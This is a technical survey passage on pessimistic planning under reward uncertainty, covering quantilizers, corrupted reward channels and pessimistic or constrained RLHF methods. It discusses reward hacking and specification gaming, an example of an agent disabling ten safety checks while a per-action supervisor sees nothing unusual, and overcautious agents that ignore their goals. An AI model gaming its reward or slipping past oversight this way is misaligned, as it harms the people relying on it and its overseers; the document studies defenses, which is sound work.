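Per-step pessimism removes the reason to learn even when there are only two hypotheses. An agent that assumes the worst reward at every step expects 0 from either action, now and later, whatever it observes. It can still learn if it discards refuted hypotheses before making each new plan, but it won't plan actions to gather information.

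### Asking the designer

A robot in Lavaland can't learn this way, because it sees the terrain but not whether its designer approves. It has to get that information from a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava, so they expect follow-up questions to be important.

Decision analysts have studied such questions under the name of preference robust optimization. The planner starts with a large set of utility functions and asks the person to compare pairs of uncertain prospects. Each answer adds a linear inequality that the true utility function must satisfy, which shrinks the set (*Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, 2023). Planning for the worst case over a set that is still large can be overly conservative, so *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction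 of Conservatism* (2025) reduces the set further before optimizing. This makes the planner less cautious but weakens the guarantee, since the reduced set may no longer contain the true utility function.

Calculating the current plan's maximum regret can help in choosing what to ask, because it identifies the reward function under which the plan falls furthest short of the best one. A question that could rule out this function is likely to be useful.

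A designer's answers about whole plans are of little use to a per-step agent. Suppose the reward for each of two unfamiliar terrains lies between −1 and 1, and the designer confirms that a path crossing both is worth at least 0 in total. The path's score rises from −2 to 0 under per-policy pessimism, but its per-step score stays at −2 because either terrain could still be worth −1 on its own. To help a per-step agent, the designer would have to judge each terrain separately, which is harder for someone who can recognize a good route but has never assigned values to individual terrains.

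Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combined questions with cautious planning on 12-by-12 grids. Each question offered several candidate reward functions, and a simulated designer chose the one that led to the best behavior in each of five or ten environments. The agent identified the intended reward exactly after one to six questions (10 to 30 answers). An earlier method that used only one environment came close after about 50 questions but never found the reward exactly. A real person would probably need more questions, because the simulated designer knew the true reward function and only had to compare results.

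While still unsure of the reward, the agent either planned for the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards in each state, or subtracted a multiple of the variance from each state's average reward. A small variance penalty gave the best balance between reward and certainty. The cautious agents sometimes ignored their goal and stayed near the start, which Liampas calls blindness to success. The resulting loss disappeared at about the time the agent became sure of the reward. All the rules worked state by state, so the experiment doesn't show how a whole-policy rule would have compared. It suggests, though, that overcaution does less harm when the agent can soon resolve its uncertainty by asking about the reward.

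### Which level fits a fixed objective

If the designer's objective is fixed but unknown, it doesn't change between steps or in response to the agent's random choices. Per-policy pessimism therefore gives the highest valid guarantee, and the linear program makes it practical to compute. Per-policy pessimism also uses evidence about total rewards and doesn't depend on when the rewards are recorded.

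The case for per-step pessimism is that the true reward may not be in the set of hypotheses. A hedge can then fail badly, as AB did in the A/B/C example under the overlooked third hypothesis. The per-step agent doesn't rely on such hedges, doesn't need to randomize and can replan at any time. In Lavaland, with few samples and unfamiliar terrain, these advantages may well have outweighed the lost value.

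But this protection is haphazard, because per-step pessimism only recombines rewards that the agent has already considered. If no sampled reward makes lava harmful, the per-step agent will drive through it too. Improving the set of rewards helps more, for example by adding samples or deliberately including bad weights for every unfamiliar feature, and per-policy pessimism can use such a set without giving up sure gains. Where developers can't improve the set, the per-step rule is a reasonable stopgap for features whose weights are independent.

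Per-episode pessimism is appropriate less often than it might seem. When an assistant serves a different person in each episode, the unknown objective changes each time, but each person's wishes still don't depend on the assistant's random choices. The per-policy score therefore remains a valid lower bound on the expected return for each person. The per-episode score suits a judge who decides what to criticize after seeing the result. A designer may also choose it to rule out random choices that could leave one person with nothing.

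### When preferences change

Preferences can also change while the agent is acting. Liu, Chen and Xu (2021), in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, give the example of wearing a mask, which people valued far more at the peak of the COVID-19 epidemic than in normal times. They let the unknown utility function at each stage depend on everything that has happened so far, and prove that the resulting set is rectangular. The agent can then calculate its plan backward from the last stage, and the plan is time-consistent. If the utility function at each stage cannot depend on what has happened, the plan may not be time-consistent.

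In the example of the robot with two possible sites, if t can differ between the sites, the worst case is t = 1 at site 1, which makes the work there worthless, and t = 0 at site 2, which makes the job harmful. The robot therefore declines the job from the beginning and has no reason to change its mind later, but its guarantee falls from 0.25 to 0. This is the right answer if people's wishes at one site are no evidence of their wishes at the other. If t describes one lasting preference, the robot gives up 0.25 to guard against a case that can't occur, because t must have the same value at both sites.

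A changing reward function doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst at every step. Some changes follow a known rule, as when a habit grows with past consumption, and the agent can include the habit in its state. Other changes are random. *Multistage Robust Average Randomized Spectral Risk Optimization* (2024) treats preferences as varying randomly from stage to stage and takes a new worst case over the possible distributions at each stage. This is appropriate if the distribution itself may change without limit. If the distribution stays the same and the agent maximizes expected reward, only the average matters, as with the drone in gusty wind, and a single worst case for the policy is enough.

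The designer's answers also go out of date if the objective changes. With a fixed objective, every correct answer permanently shrinks the set of possible reward functions, so the agent becomes less cautious the longer it works for the same person. If preferences drift, the set has to grow again as the answers get older. An agent that asked about masks in 2019 and never asked again would have been confident and wrong a year later, whether it assumed the worst reward function per step, per trajectory or per policy.

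## Staying close to trusted behaviour: limits on single actions or on whole policies

To plan for the worst objective, an agent needs a list of the objectives it considers possible. A designer who can't supply a good list may still know of acceptable behaviour, such as how people normally do the job. The agent can then pursue the written objective while staying close to that behaviour.

Jessica Taylor proposed a simple rule of this kind, the quantilizer, in 2015. It needs a trusted distribution D over the options, such as the probabilities with which a person would choose each one. The quantilizer ranks the options by the written objective U, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and draws one at random, in proportion to its probability under D. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the research institute where Taylor worked, describes the result as a compromise between a human and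 a maximizer. The agent imitates D when q = 1, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-ranked option that has nonzero probability under D.

### The guarantee for a single choice

Suppose every option a has a hidden cost c(a) ≥ 0 that U leaves out. The quantilizer drops the options below its cutoff and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. This multiplies each probability by at most 1/q, so the probability Q(a) of choosing a is at most D(a)/q. It follows that

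Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden damage is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted behaviour. Suppose a person picks among 100 plans with equal probability, and only one of them does hidden damage, of 50. The person's expected damage is 0.5. If that plan also ranks highest, a maximizer always picks it and does damage of 50. A 0.1-quantilizer picks it one time in ten, for an expected damage of 5.

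Taylor also proved that no rule with the same guarantee scores higher on the written objective. Let S be any rule, and let t be the largest value of S(a)/D(a) over all options a. If the whole hidden cost lies on the option with that ratio, S has exactly t times the expected cost of D. A rule with a guaranteed factor of t must therefore never choose an option more than t times as often as D does. The highest-scoring rule within this limit gives the top options t times their trusted probability until the probabilities add up to 1, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

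An agent that always picks the same option a has a factor of 1/D(a), which has no upper limit when the options form a continuum. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that many algorithms that reward similarity to demonstrations still have this weakness. They maximize a weighted sum of reward and similarity, so they also settle on a single action.

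The q with the best guarantee depends on how much hidden cost the trusted behaviour has. If its expected hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. Suppose trusted options have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and k = 2. The guarantee is then 100 − 50q − 2/q, which peaks at 80 when q = 0.2. Imitation (q = 1) guarantees 48, and q = 0.01 guarantees only about −100. If k is 50 or more, imitation has the best guarantee.

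All of this assumes that the omitted effects can only do harm. If half of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, the hidden effects average to zero, but the top-ranked half may consist entirely of harmful actions. Carey shows that a weaker guarantee holds when hidden benefits have a known upper limit. When hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. When harms are limited and benefits are not, either imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

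### Ten choices in a row

For a task with T steps, the designer can apply the rule to whole policies or to single actions. Applying it to whole policies leaves the proof unchanged, and the factor is 1/q for any T.

If the agent quantilizes each action separately, each step can make the chosen action up to 1/q times as likely as under the trusted policy. A trajectory's probability is the product of its action and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities are the same under both policies. Over T steps, a trajectory can therefore become up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the trusted policy. The table shows how quickly this factor grows.

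| Steps | Factor with the top 10% of whole policies | Factor with the top 10% at each step | q per step that keeps the factor at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 0.79 |
| 100 | 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.98 |

The worst case can occur. Suppose a machine does serious harm only if an operator switches off ten safety checks in a row, and a trusted operator switches off each one with probability 0.1. The operator switches off all ten once in 10 billion runs. If switching off a check always ranks highest on the written objective, an agent that draws from the top 10% of actions at each step switches off all ten every time, whereas an agent that draws from the top 10% of whole plans does so at most once in a billion runs. A supervisor who compares single actions with the operator's habits would see nothing very unusual in the first agent, since the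 operator takes each of those actions a tenth of the time.

To keep the factor at 10 over ten steps, the factors for the separate steps must multiply to no more than 10. The agent can use q = 0.79 throughout, discarding the lowest-ranked fifth of actions at each step, or it can use q = 0.1 at one important step and imitate at the other nine. Ranking whole plans does better than either. If the ten actions' scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, discarding the lowest fifth at each step raises the expected total by 3.6, using q = 0.1 at one step raises it by 1.8, and drawing from the top 10% of whole plans raises it by 5.5.

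Newer methods limit the same ratio for continuous actions, whereas the KL penalties common in language-model training limit an average of its logarithm. *SPoRt* (2025) adjusts a policy trained for a task so that its ratio to a base policy stays finite. If both policies draw an action from normal distributions with different centers, the ratio is finite only when the adjusted distribution is narrower than the base distribution. For example, if it is half as wide and its center has moved by one standard deviation of the base distribution, no action becomes more than 3.9 times as likely. Over ten such steps, a sequence of actions could still become up to about 800,000 times as likely.

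### Why the finer limit is the weaker one

With a minimum over hypotheses, per-step pessimism gave the lowest and most cautious score because the opponent could choose again at every step. A per-step limit on behaviour instead gives a weaker guarantee than a limit on the whole policy, because the agent can move further from trusted behaviour each time the limit renews.

Nested CVaR let the opponent multiply the probability of a bad outcome at every step. A per-action quantilizer does the same to the probability of the actions it ranks highest, and hidden costs may rise as a result. The ordering of worst cases still holds for any given policy and set of hidden cost functions.

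### When the factor stays at 1/q

The compounding disappears if the harm at each step depends only on that step's action and earlier actions don't affect later situations. The expected harm at each step is then at most 1/q times the trusted policy's, and so is the expected total. An agent that answers ten unrelated emails might come close to this, if the harm from a bad reply depends only on that reply. A particular set of ten replies can still become 10 billion times as likely as under the trusted policy, but the bound on total harm still holds because none of the harm depends on the whole set.

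For such tasks, quantilizing each action is better. With 1,000 unrelated emails and normally distributed scores, drawing from the top 10% of complete sets of replies improves the average reply by only about 0.06 standard deviations, because good and bad replies nearly balance in almost every set. Drawing each reply from the top 10% improves the average by 1.75 standard deviations, with the same factor of 10. MIRI mentions Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this averaging out is one way that can happen.

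In many tasks, costs add up over the steps but earlier actions also determine which situations come later. Vanessa Kosoy's approach, in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), handles this by attaching an unknown, non-negative penalty to each state. Let Z_π(s) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s, and let σ be the trusted policy. If the penalty averages at most η under σ, the agent maximizes

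E_π[R] − η · max_s Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s),

where E_π[R] is its average written reward. The last term is the worst case, in which the whole penalty lies on the state where π has most increased the time spent. This is per-policy pessimism, since one penalty function applies throughout.

Suppose a trusted robot spends 50% of its time in room A, 40% in room B and 10% in room C, where it earns 0, 5 and 20 per step. Under this trusted policy, a hidden penalty averages at most 2 per step, so the robot earns 4 before the penalty and is guaranteed at least 2 after it. Always staying in C earns 20 but guarantees 0, because the hidden penalty there could be 20. If the robot can divide its time freely, the policy with the highest guarantee spends 20% of the time in C and 80% in B. It earns 8 and guarantees 4, because doubling the time in both rooms can at most double the average penalty to 4.

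The rule also gives different results for the emails and the safety checks. If each state records the current email and reply, quantilizing each reply makes no state more than ten times as frequent. But the state with all ten checks disabled becomes 10 billion times as frequent if the agent always tries to reach it, so the worst-case penalty is very large. Compounding therefore affects the penalty only when earlier actions lead to a state that the trusted policy rarely reaches.

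Kosoy finds the best policy in polynomial time with a linear program much like the one for uncertain rewards. The program adds one condition for each state that the trusted policy visits and excludes all other states. However, the model can represent harm that depends on a combination of events only if the state records that combination.

### When some rewards are false

A trusted distribution doesn't have to come from people. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers agents whose observed rewards are false in some states. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward.

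In the simplest case, the agent can reach every state and stay there. At most m of the N states have false rewards, and high true rewards are common. At least half of the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays in it. With the best δ, its average loss per step is at most

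1 − (1 − √(m/N))²

on a scale from 0 to 1. If 0.1% of the states are false, this is about 0.06. Under the same conditions, an agent that simply maximizes observed reward can lose almost everything.

Most agents can't get much reward by staying in one state, so they have to choose among policies. Drawing at random from the policies with high observed reward may not help, because even if states with false rewards are rare, many of these policies may be different routes to the same broken sensor. If 999 of the 1,000 highest-scoring policies lead there, a random choice among them is nearly always wrong. The 1/q rule still holds, but it offers little protection when the average hidden harm under the base distribution is already high.

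Everitt and colleagues look for policies that earn their rewards in separate groups of states, where every state in a group contributes substantially. The agent draws a state at random from all the groups and follows the policy attached to that state's group, so a policy that earns reward in many states is more likely to be chosen than one that depends on a single state. With N_δ states in the groups, the average loss is at most 1 − δ(1 − m/N_δ). If the agent has to spend most of its time travelling between rewards, the groups may exist only for very small δ. Everitt and colleagues also consider the method impractical because it has to estimate the value of every stationary policy.

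One test of the simpler method used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and up to four goal tiles were worth 0.9. With four goals, an ordinary learning algorithm averaged a true reward of 0.009, while the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on δ. With one goal, the quantilizing agents' averages fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. Results also varied widely between runs, because the agent picks a tile once and then stays. With four goals and one false tile above the cutoff, even an ideal quantilizer ends up on the false tile in a fifth of runs and earns nothing.

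### Trying it with demonstrations

Carey's experiments applied the idea to whole episodes. The researchers recorded people playing simple games, ranked the recordings by a deliberately flawed reward, and trained neural networks to imitate only the top fraction. In one game, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to stay upright and move ahead, but the flawed reward was for leaning forward, and an agent that maximized it leaned forward and fell over.

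The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximizers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better in the hopping robot game with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in a driving game and a pinball game. The theory's guarantee applied only to pinball, because it was the only game in which hidden effects could only do harm.

Carey suggests that errors may have arisen because the agents had only samples from the trusted distribution and because the networks only approximated the quantilizer. Small samples seriously limit whole-episode methods. The top 1% contains only 38 of the 3,835 hopping runs and about four of the 380 pinball games.

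### Finding whole policies worth using

LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a comment in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought calls training one an open problem. The policy-level version is especially demanding because recordings show only a tiny part of what a person might do in a long task, and the agent has to evaluate complete policies before it can rank them.

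If a model that imitates people can generate complete plans, the agent can draw n of them and use the one with the highest score. This makes no plan more than n times as likely as it is under the model, so with ten draws the factor is at most 10. But this bound is relative to the imitation model, which may make mistakes that people don't. For a known MDP of manageable size, Kosoy's linear program requires no sampling.

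Useful long plans may also be very rare under the trusted distribution. Let p be the trusted probability of a useful plan and r that of a disastrous one. A quantilizer picks a useful plan with probability at most p/q, so q can be at most 2p if the quantilizer is to have an even chance of success. The bound on the probability of disaster, r/q, is then at least r/(2p). If p is one in a million and r is one in a billion, the bound can be as low as 0.05%. If r equals p, it is at least 50%.

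The method can therefore still be useful when useful plans are rare, as long as disastrous plans are much rarer. This is hard to check, because nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion frequency from a few thousand demonstrations. Quantilizing each action makes unusual plans easier to find, but only because it lets a plan's probability rise by a much larger factor, up to (1/q)^T.

Carey's blog post *When to use quantilization* (2019) suggests looking for tasks where a modest improvement on human performance is enough. The written reward and the demonstrations must together cover everything important, and the agent must not make large unseen benefits rarer. Some fairly common actions must also score enough higher on the written reward to justify departing from imitation. The post leaves open whether any realistic and important tasks meet these conditions.

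Designers can also make per-action limits safer by dividing work into short tasks and having someone check for and undo any side effects before the next task begins, which comes closer to the case in which harm doesn't carry over. This precaution matters most for actions that could remove the limit itself. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will avoid handing its task to a maximizer if doing so is unlikely enough under the trusted distribution. A whole-policy limit covers that decision however the agent carries it out, but a limit on single actions might not, because the agent could build the maximizer through a long series of small changes, each common in ordinary programming.

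## Language models: reward bounds and harm limits per response or on average

Developers of language models also keep a new policy close to a trusted one, usually by penalizing its distance from an earlier version of the model. They combine this penalty with scores for quality and harm learned from people's choices between answers. Those scores contain errors, and developers can guard against these errors in each answer or only on average across the policy's answers.

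### From comparisons to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model r, usually a neural network, to predict these choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ on prompt x with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

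People choose y₁ 73% of the time if its reward is 1 higher than the other response's, and 95% of the time if it is 3 higher. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so we can't tell from comparisons where zero is on the reward scale.

A cost model for harm works the same way, with people choosing the more harmful response. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which people also label each response as safe or unsafe. The labels supply the missing zero point, so a positive cost means the response is unsafe.

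A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is a step, the prompt is the starting state, and the complete response is an episode. Reward and cost models normally score only complete responses, so an opponent has no separate token rewards to lower, and per-step and per-episode pessimism are the same. Both use the worst hypothesis for each response. Per-policy pessimism uses one hypothesis for the policy's average over all prompts and responses. A developer can also use one hypothesis or one limit for each prompt, which is a level between these two.

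RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the new policy π and a reference policy π_ref. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's responses. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this logarithm is a sum over tokens. The total penalty is therefore the same whether the developer applies it per token or per response.

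Because the KL penalty is an average, it allows large changes in the probabilities of rare responses. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to 1% and the others shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is only about 0.08. A quantilizer with a factor of 10 could raise the same response only to one in 100,000. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. With β = 0.5, overestimating a response's reward by 5 therefore makes it about 22,000 times too likely relative to the others.

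### One lower bound for the policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, showed how to make reward learning pessimistic. They describe each prompt and response by d known features φ(x, y) and assume that the reward is θ · φ(x, y) for some unknown weights θ. The method works as follows:

1. Find the weights θ̂ that best predict the recorded choices.
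2. For each of the n comparisons, take the difference between the two responses' features. Let Σ be the average of these differences multiplied by their own transposes, which shows the directions in which the comparisons are informative.
3. Keep every θ for which √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂)) is at most f. Here λ is a small positive number, and f shrinks roughly as √(d/n).
4. Score each policy by its lowest average reward under any θ in this set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

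If φ̄ is the average of the features over the policy's responses, the score is

(φ̄ − v) · θ̂ − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ̄ − v)‖,

where v is a fixed reference vector.

This is per-policy pessimism, because one θ applies to every prompt. A per-response version would replace φ̄ with φ(x, y) and average the resulting scores. As with the per-action penalties in offline learning, it never gives a higher score than the per-policy version.

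Suppose only the value of length is uncertain, and the true value of 100 extra words could be up to 0.5 above or below the estimate. A policy answers half its prompts with 100 words more than the reference and the other half with 100 fewer. The per-response version subtracts 0.5 from the estimated value of every answer, while the policy-level version subtracts nothing because the average length is unchanged and the errors cancel.

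As in offline learning, the policy-level bound depends on knowing the mix of situations. If users later send only prompts that get long answers, the average reward could be 0.5 below the estimate.

The reference vector v makes up for the missing zero point. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the weight of the second feature but not the first, which has the same value in both. With v = 0, the penalty on the first response grows without limit as λ approaches 0, whereas with v = (1, 0), the length in the penalty is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. The pessimistic method then estimates how much worse a policy might be than a typical response, much as Brown and colleagues compared their agent with the demonstrator.

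With high probability, the chosen policy's loss is at most a constant times f times the length in the penalty, calculated for the best policy. As in offline learning, the data therefore only need to cover the best policy well. Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four possible responses in which an agent that treats θ̂ as correct loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons above one, while the pessimistic agent's loss shrinks as 1/√n.

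The constants in the bound can be large because people almost always choose an answer that is far better than the other, which makes the size of the gap hard to estimate from their choices. Other things being equal, widening the range of possible rewards from ±1 to ±5 multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires by almost 900. The method also can't be used directly when the whole reward model is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a practical substitute because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

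### When reward models disagree

A common way to estimate a neural reward model's uncertainty is to train several and see where they disagree. Developers can use the models' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. An imaginary opponent replaces the believed distribution p of a response's reward with a worse one and pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst case is then

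−β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

This quantity approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches 0. If p is a normal distribution, the quantity equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β. For simplicity, the paper uses the same β here as in the KL penalty on the policy, but the two can differ.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 1 and the other two give it −1. The rules score it as follows.

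| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The formula above | 0.18 | −0.68 |
| Average minus variance/(2β) | 0.24 | −1.18 |
| Lowest score | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With β = 0.2, the variance penalty pushes the score below the lowest of the ten models' predictions. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a small ensemble. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models.

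All these rules apply to each response separately. A policy-level rule would average each reward model's scores over all the policy's responses and take the lowest average. For language models, this can favor a policy that gives only worthless answers. Suppose there are five reward models, and an honest answer scores 1 under all of them. For each model there is also a worthless answer that exploits its flaw, scoring 10 under that model and 0 under the other four. A policy that uses the five worthless answers equally often averages 2 under every model, so the policy-level rule ranks it above a policy that always answers honestly. The per-response minimum ranks the honest answer higher, because its lowest score is 1 and each worthless answer's is 0.

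The policy-level guarantee fails here because none of the five models is right everywhere. The per-response minimum requires only one model that doesn't overrate the response, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). But models trained on similar data often share their errors, and if all five overrate long answers, the minimum will overrate them too. Hahami and colleagues cite experiments by Coste and colleagues in which pessimistic rules reduced the exploitation of reward errors. They also cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that the minimum can do worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

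Two recent methods build pessimism into training in other ways. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and treats β · log(π/π_ref) as an implicit reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several such models and takes the lowest implicit reward for each prompt and response. It first subtracts the average reward over recorded responses to the same prompt, because these rewards also lack a common zero point. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a single reward model to give low scores to a policy that picks the highest-scoring of several samples. This is closer to per-policy pessimism, because one reward model has to cover all the policy's responses.

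### Pessimism when choosing among answers

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, sample N answers and use the one with the highest reward (best-of-N). A larger N improves the choice at first, but it also increases the chance of picking an overrated answer.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unusual answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from each answer's reward. They tested this on a three-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

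| Selection by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Subtracting the penalty from the reward model's score worked best on GSM8K, the only dataset used to train the penalty network. On the two harder datasets, ignoring the reward model worked better because its scores were too misleading for the penalty to correct.

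The penalty may partly detect formatting. In one example, a long and incorrect answer ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty, but it had also failed to give its result in the required format. Larger penalty networks reproduced the features with about half the error but led to slightly fewer correct answers, apparently because they could also predict the features of unusual answers.

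Yu and colleagues contrast their method with a 2025 proposal by Huang and colleagues that limits how far the distribution of selected answers may move from the original model's. Huang and colleagues prove that their method doesn't deteriorate as N grows, but according to Yu and colleagues it rarely beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. A per-answer penalty can be larger where the reward model is less reliable, while a limit on the distribution treats all unusual answers alike. These experiments measured whether answers were correct, so they don't show how well the penalty would work against harmful ones.

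### A limit on average harm

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, maximizes reward while limiting the average cost over prompts and responses to at most 0. Suppose nine responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +8. The average is −0.1, so the policy meets the limit even though one response in ten is unsafe.

Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. The same kind of cancellation occurs between episodes in constrained MDPs. If the ten responses answer ten different prompts, a separate limit on each prompt's average would catch the unsafe one. If they are ten samples for the same prompt, only a limit on each response would catch it.

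Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) report a policy like this in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. The model they picked as their best had an average cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70. If the costs were normally distributed, about 49% of its responses would be unsafe. Another version had an average cost of −9.47 and a standard deviation of 12.41, which would make about 22% of its responses unsafe, but it had a lower reward. Because the first model already met the limit on average cost, the second model's extra safety gave it no advantage in the selection.

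### Counting only positive costs

Peng and colleagues' alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). Safe responses then count as 0, and the ten responses above have an average of 0.8 instead of −0.1. In each round of training, the algorithm does the following:

1. It generates responses to a batch of prompts and scores their reward and cost.
2. For safe responses, it adjusts the policy to increase reward only.
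3. For unsafe responses, it adjusts the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ.
4. It raises λ in proportion to the batch's average positive cost, up to a fixed maximum.

Safe RLHF lowers λ when the average cost is below the limit, but RePO never does. Peng and colleagues prove that if λ can grow without limit, the problem is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe. If λ has a maximum, a large enough reward can still outweigh the cost of an unsafe response. At λ = 5, an answer with a cost of 2 is worthwhile if it adds more than 10 to the reward. The average positive cost also doesn't determine how many responses are unsafe. In a batch of ten, one response at +8 gives the same average as eight at +1, which is 0.8.

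Peng and colleagues tested RePO against Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains directly on comparisons, for safety and helpfulness in turn. The table shows the percentage of responses that the cost model and GPT-4 rated safe.

| Method | Alpaca-7B, cost model | Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | Llama3.2-3B, cost model | Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0 | 23.7 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
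| Safe RLHF | 90.6 | 51.2 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| SACPO | 80.7 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| RePO | 96.1 | 72.0 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

RePO also slightly increased the average reward of both models, while Safe RLHF reduced it. Since the cost model that scored the responses had also guided RePO's training, the 96.1% is probably too high. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe, though partly on different prompts. It still put RePO first by a wide margin, which is better evidence for counting only positive costs. For Alpaca-7B, however, other researchers had already released the competing models, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

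### Brittle limits and unreliable costs

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that a limit on single responses requires a worst case over all possible responses, which makes the optimization brittle because it depends on the largest violation. A strict limit is unrealistic, because a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. But RePO averages the positive costs of the responses it samples instead of searching for the worst one, so the objection applies more to the ideal that RePO approximates than to the algorithm itself. Pandit and colleagues' experiments with Safe RLHF and SACPO don't test the objection.

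Their own method, CS-RLHF, penalizes the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, so safe responses can still compensate for unsafe ones. They can compensate for less than in Safe RLHF, because the cost model scores each response between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). With a limit of 0.05, a safe response can offset at most 0.05 of the excess from unsafe ones. Nine responses at 0.02 and one at 0.9 therefore exceed the limit, with an average of 0.108. On Safe RLHF's scale, a safe response can offset any amount if its cost is low enough.

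Pandit and colleagues prove that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if the penalty weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, the weight must be at least 1,000. A weight of 10 gives no useful guarantee, because ε is then 1 and costs never exceed 1. In practice, they use a fixed, moderate weight and rely on experiments.

Their more important finding may be that Safe RLHF's cost model is unreliable. Of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe, but the cost model rated only 94 as safe. It rated advice to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the answer mentioned lockpicks. Pandit and colleagues blame the training data. Twenty responses to a prompt give 190 comparisons but only 20 safety labels, so training the model to rank one safe response above another can push the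 lower-ranked one's score across zero and into the unsafe range.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, Pandit and colleagues' model was less harmful than the Safe RLHF model in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. But they changed both the cost model and the penalty, so we can't tell from this result which change helped.

Random errors in the cost model can make safe responses look harmful under a per-response limit, but they tend to cancel out in an average. Suppose every response is safe with a true cost of −1, but the cost model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The measured average stays at −1, but the average positive cost is about 0.4, and 31% of the responses look unsafe. RePO would keep raising λ to remove harm that isn't there, and the model might become overcautious. A limit on the average, however, depends on the size of every cost, including how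 far below zero a safe answer lies. A per-response limit depends mainly on whether the cost model puts each answer on the correct side of zero.

### Testing before release

Like Philip Thomas and colleagues in safe policy improvement, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, test a new policy on data that they did not use in training. During training they require the average cost plus a safety margin to stay below the limit. They then measure the finished model's costs on m unused prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound,

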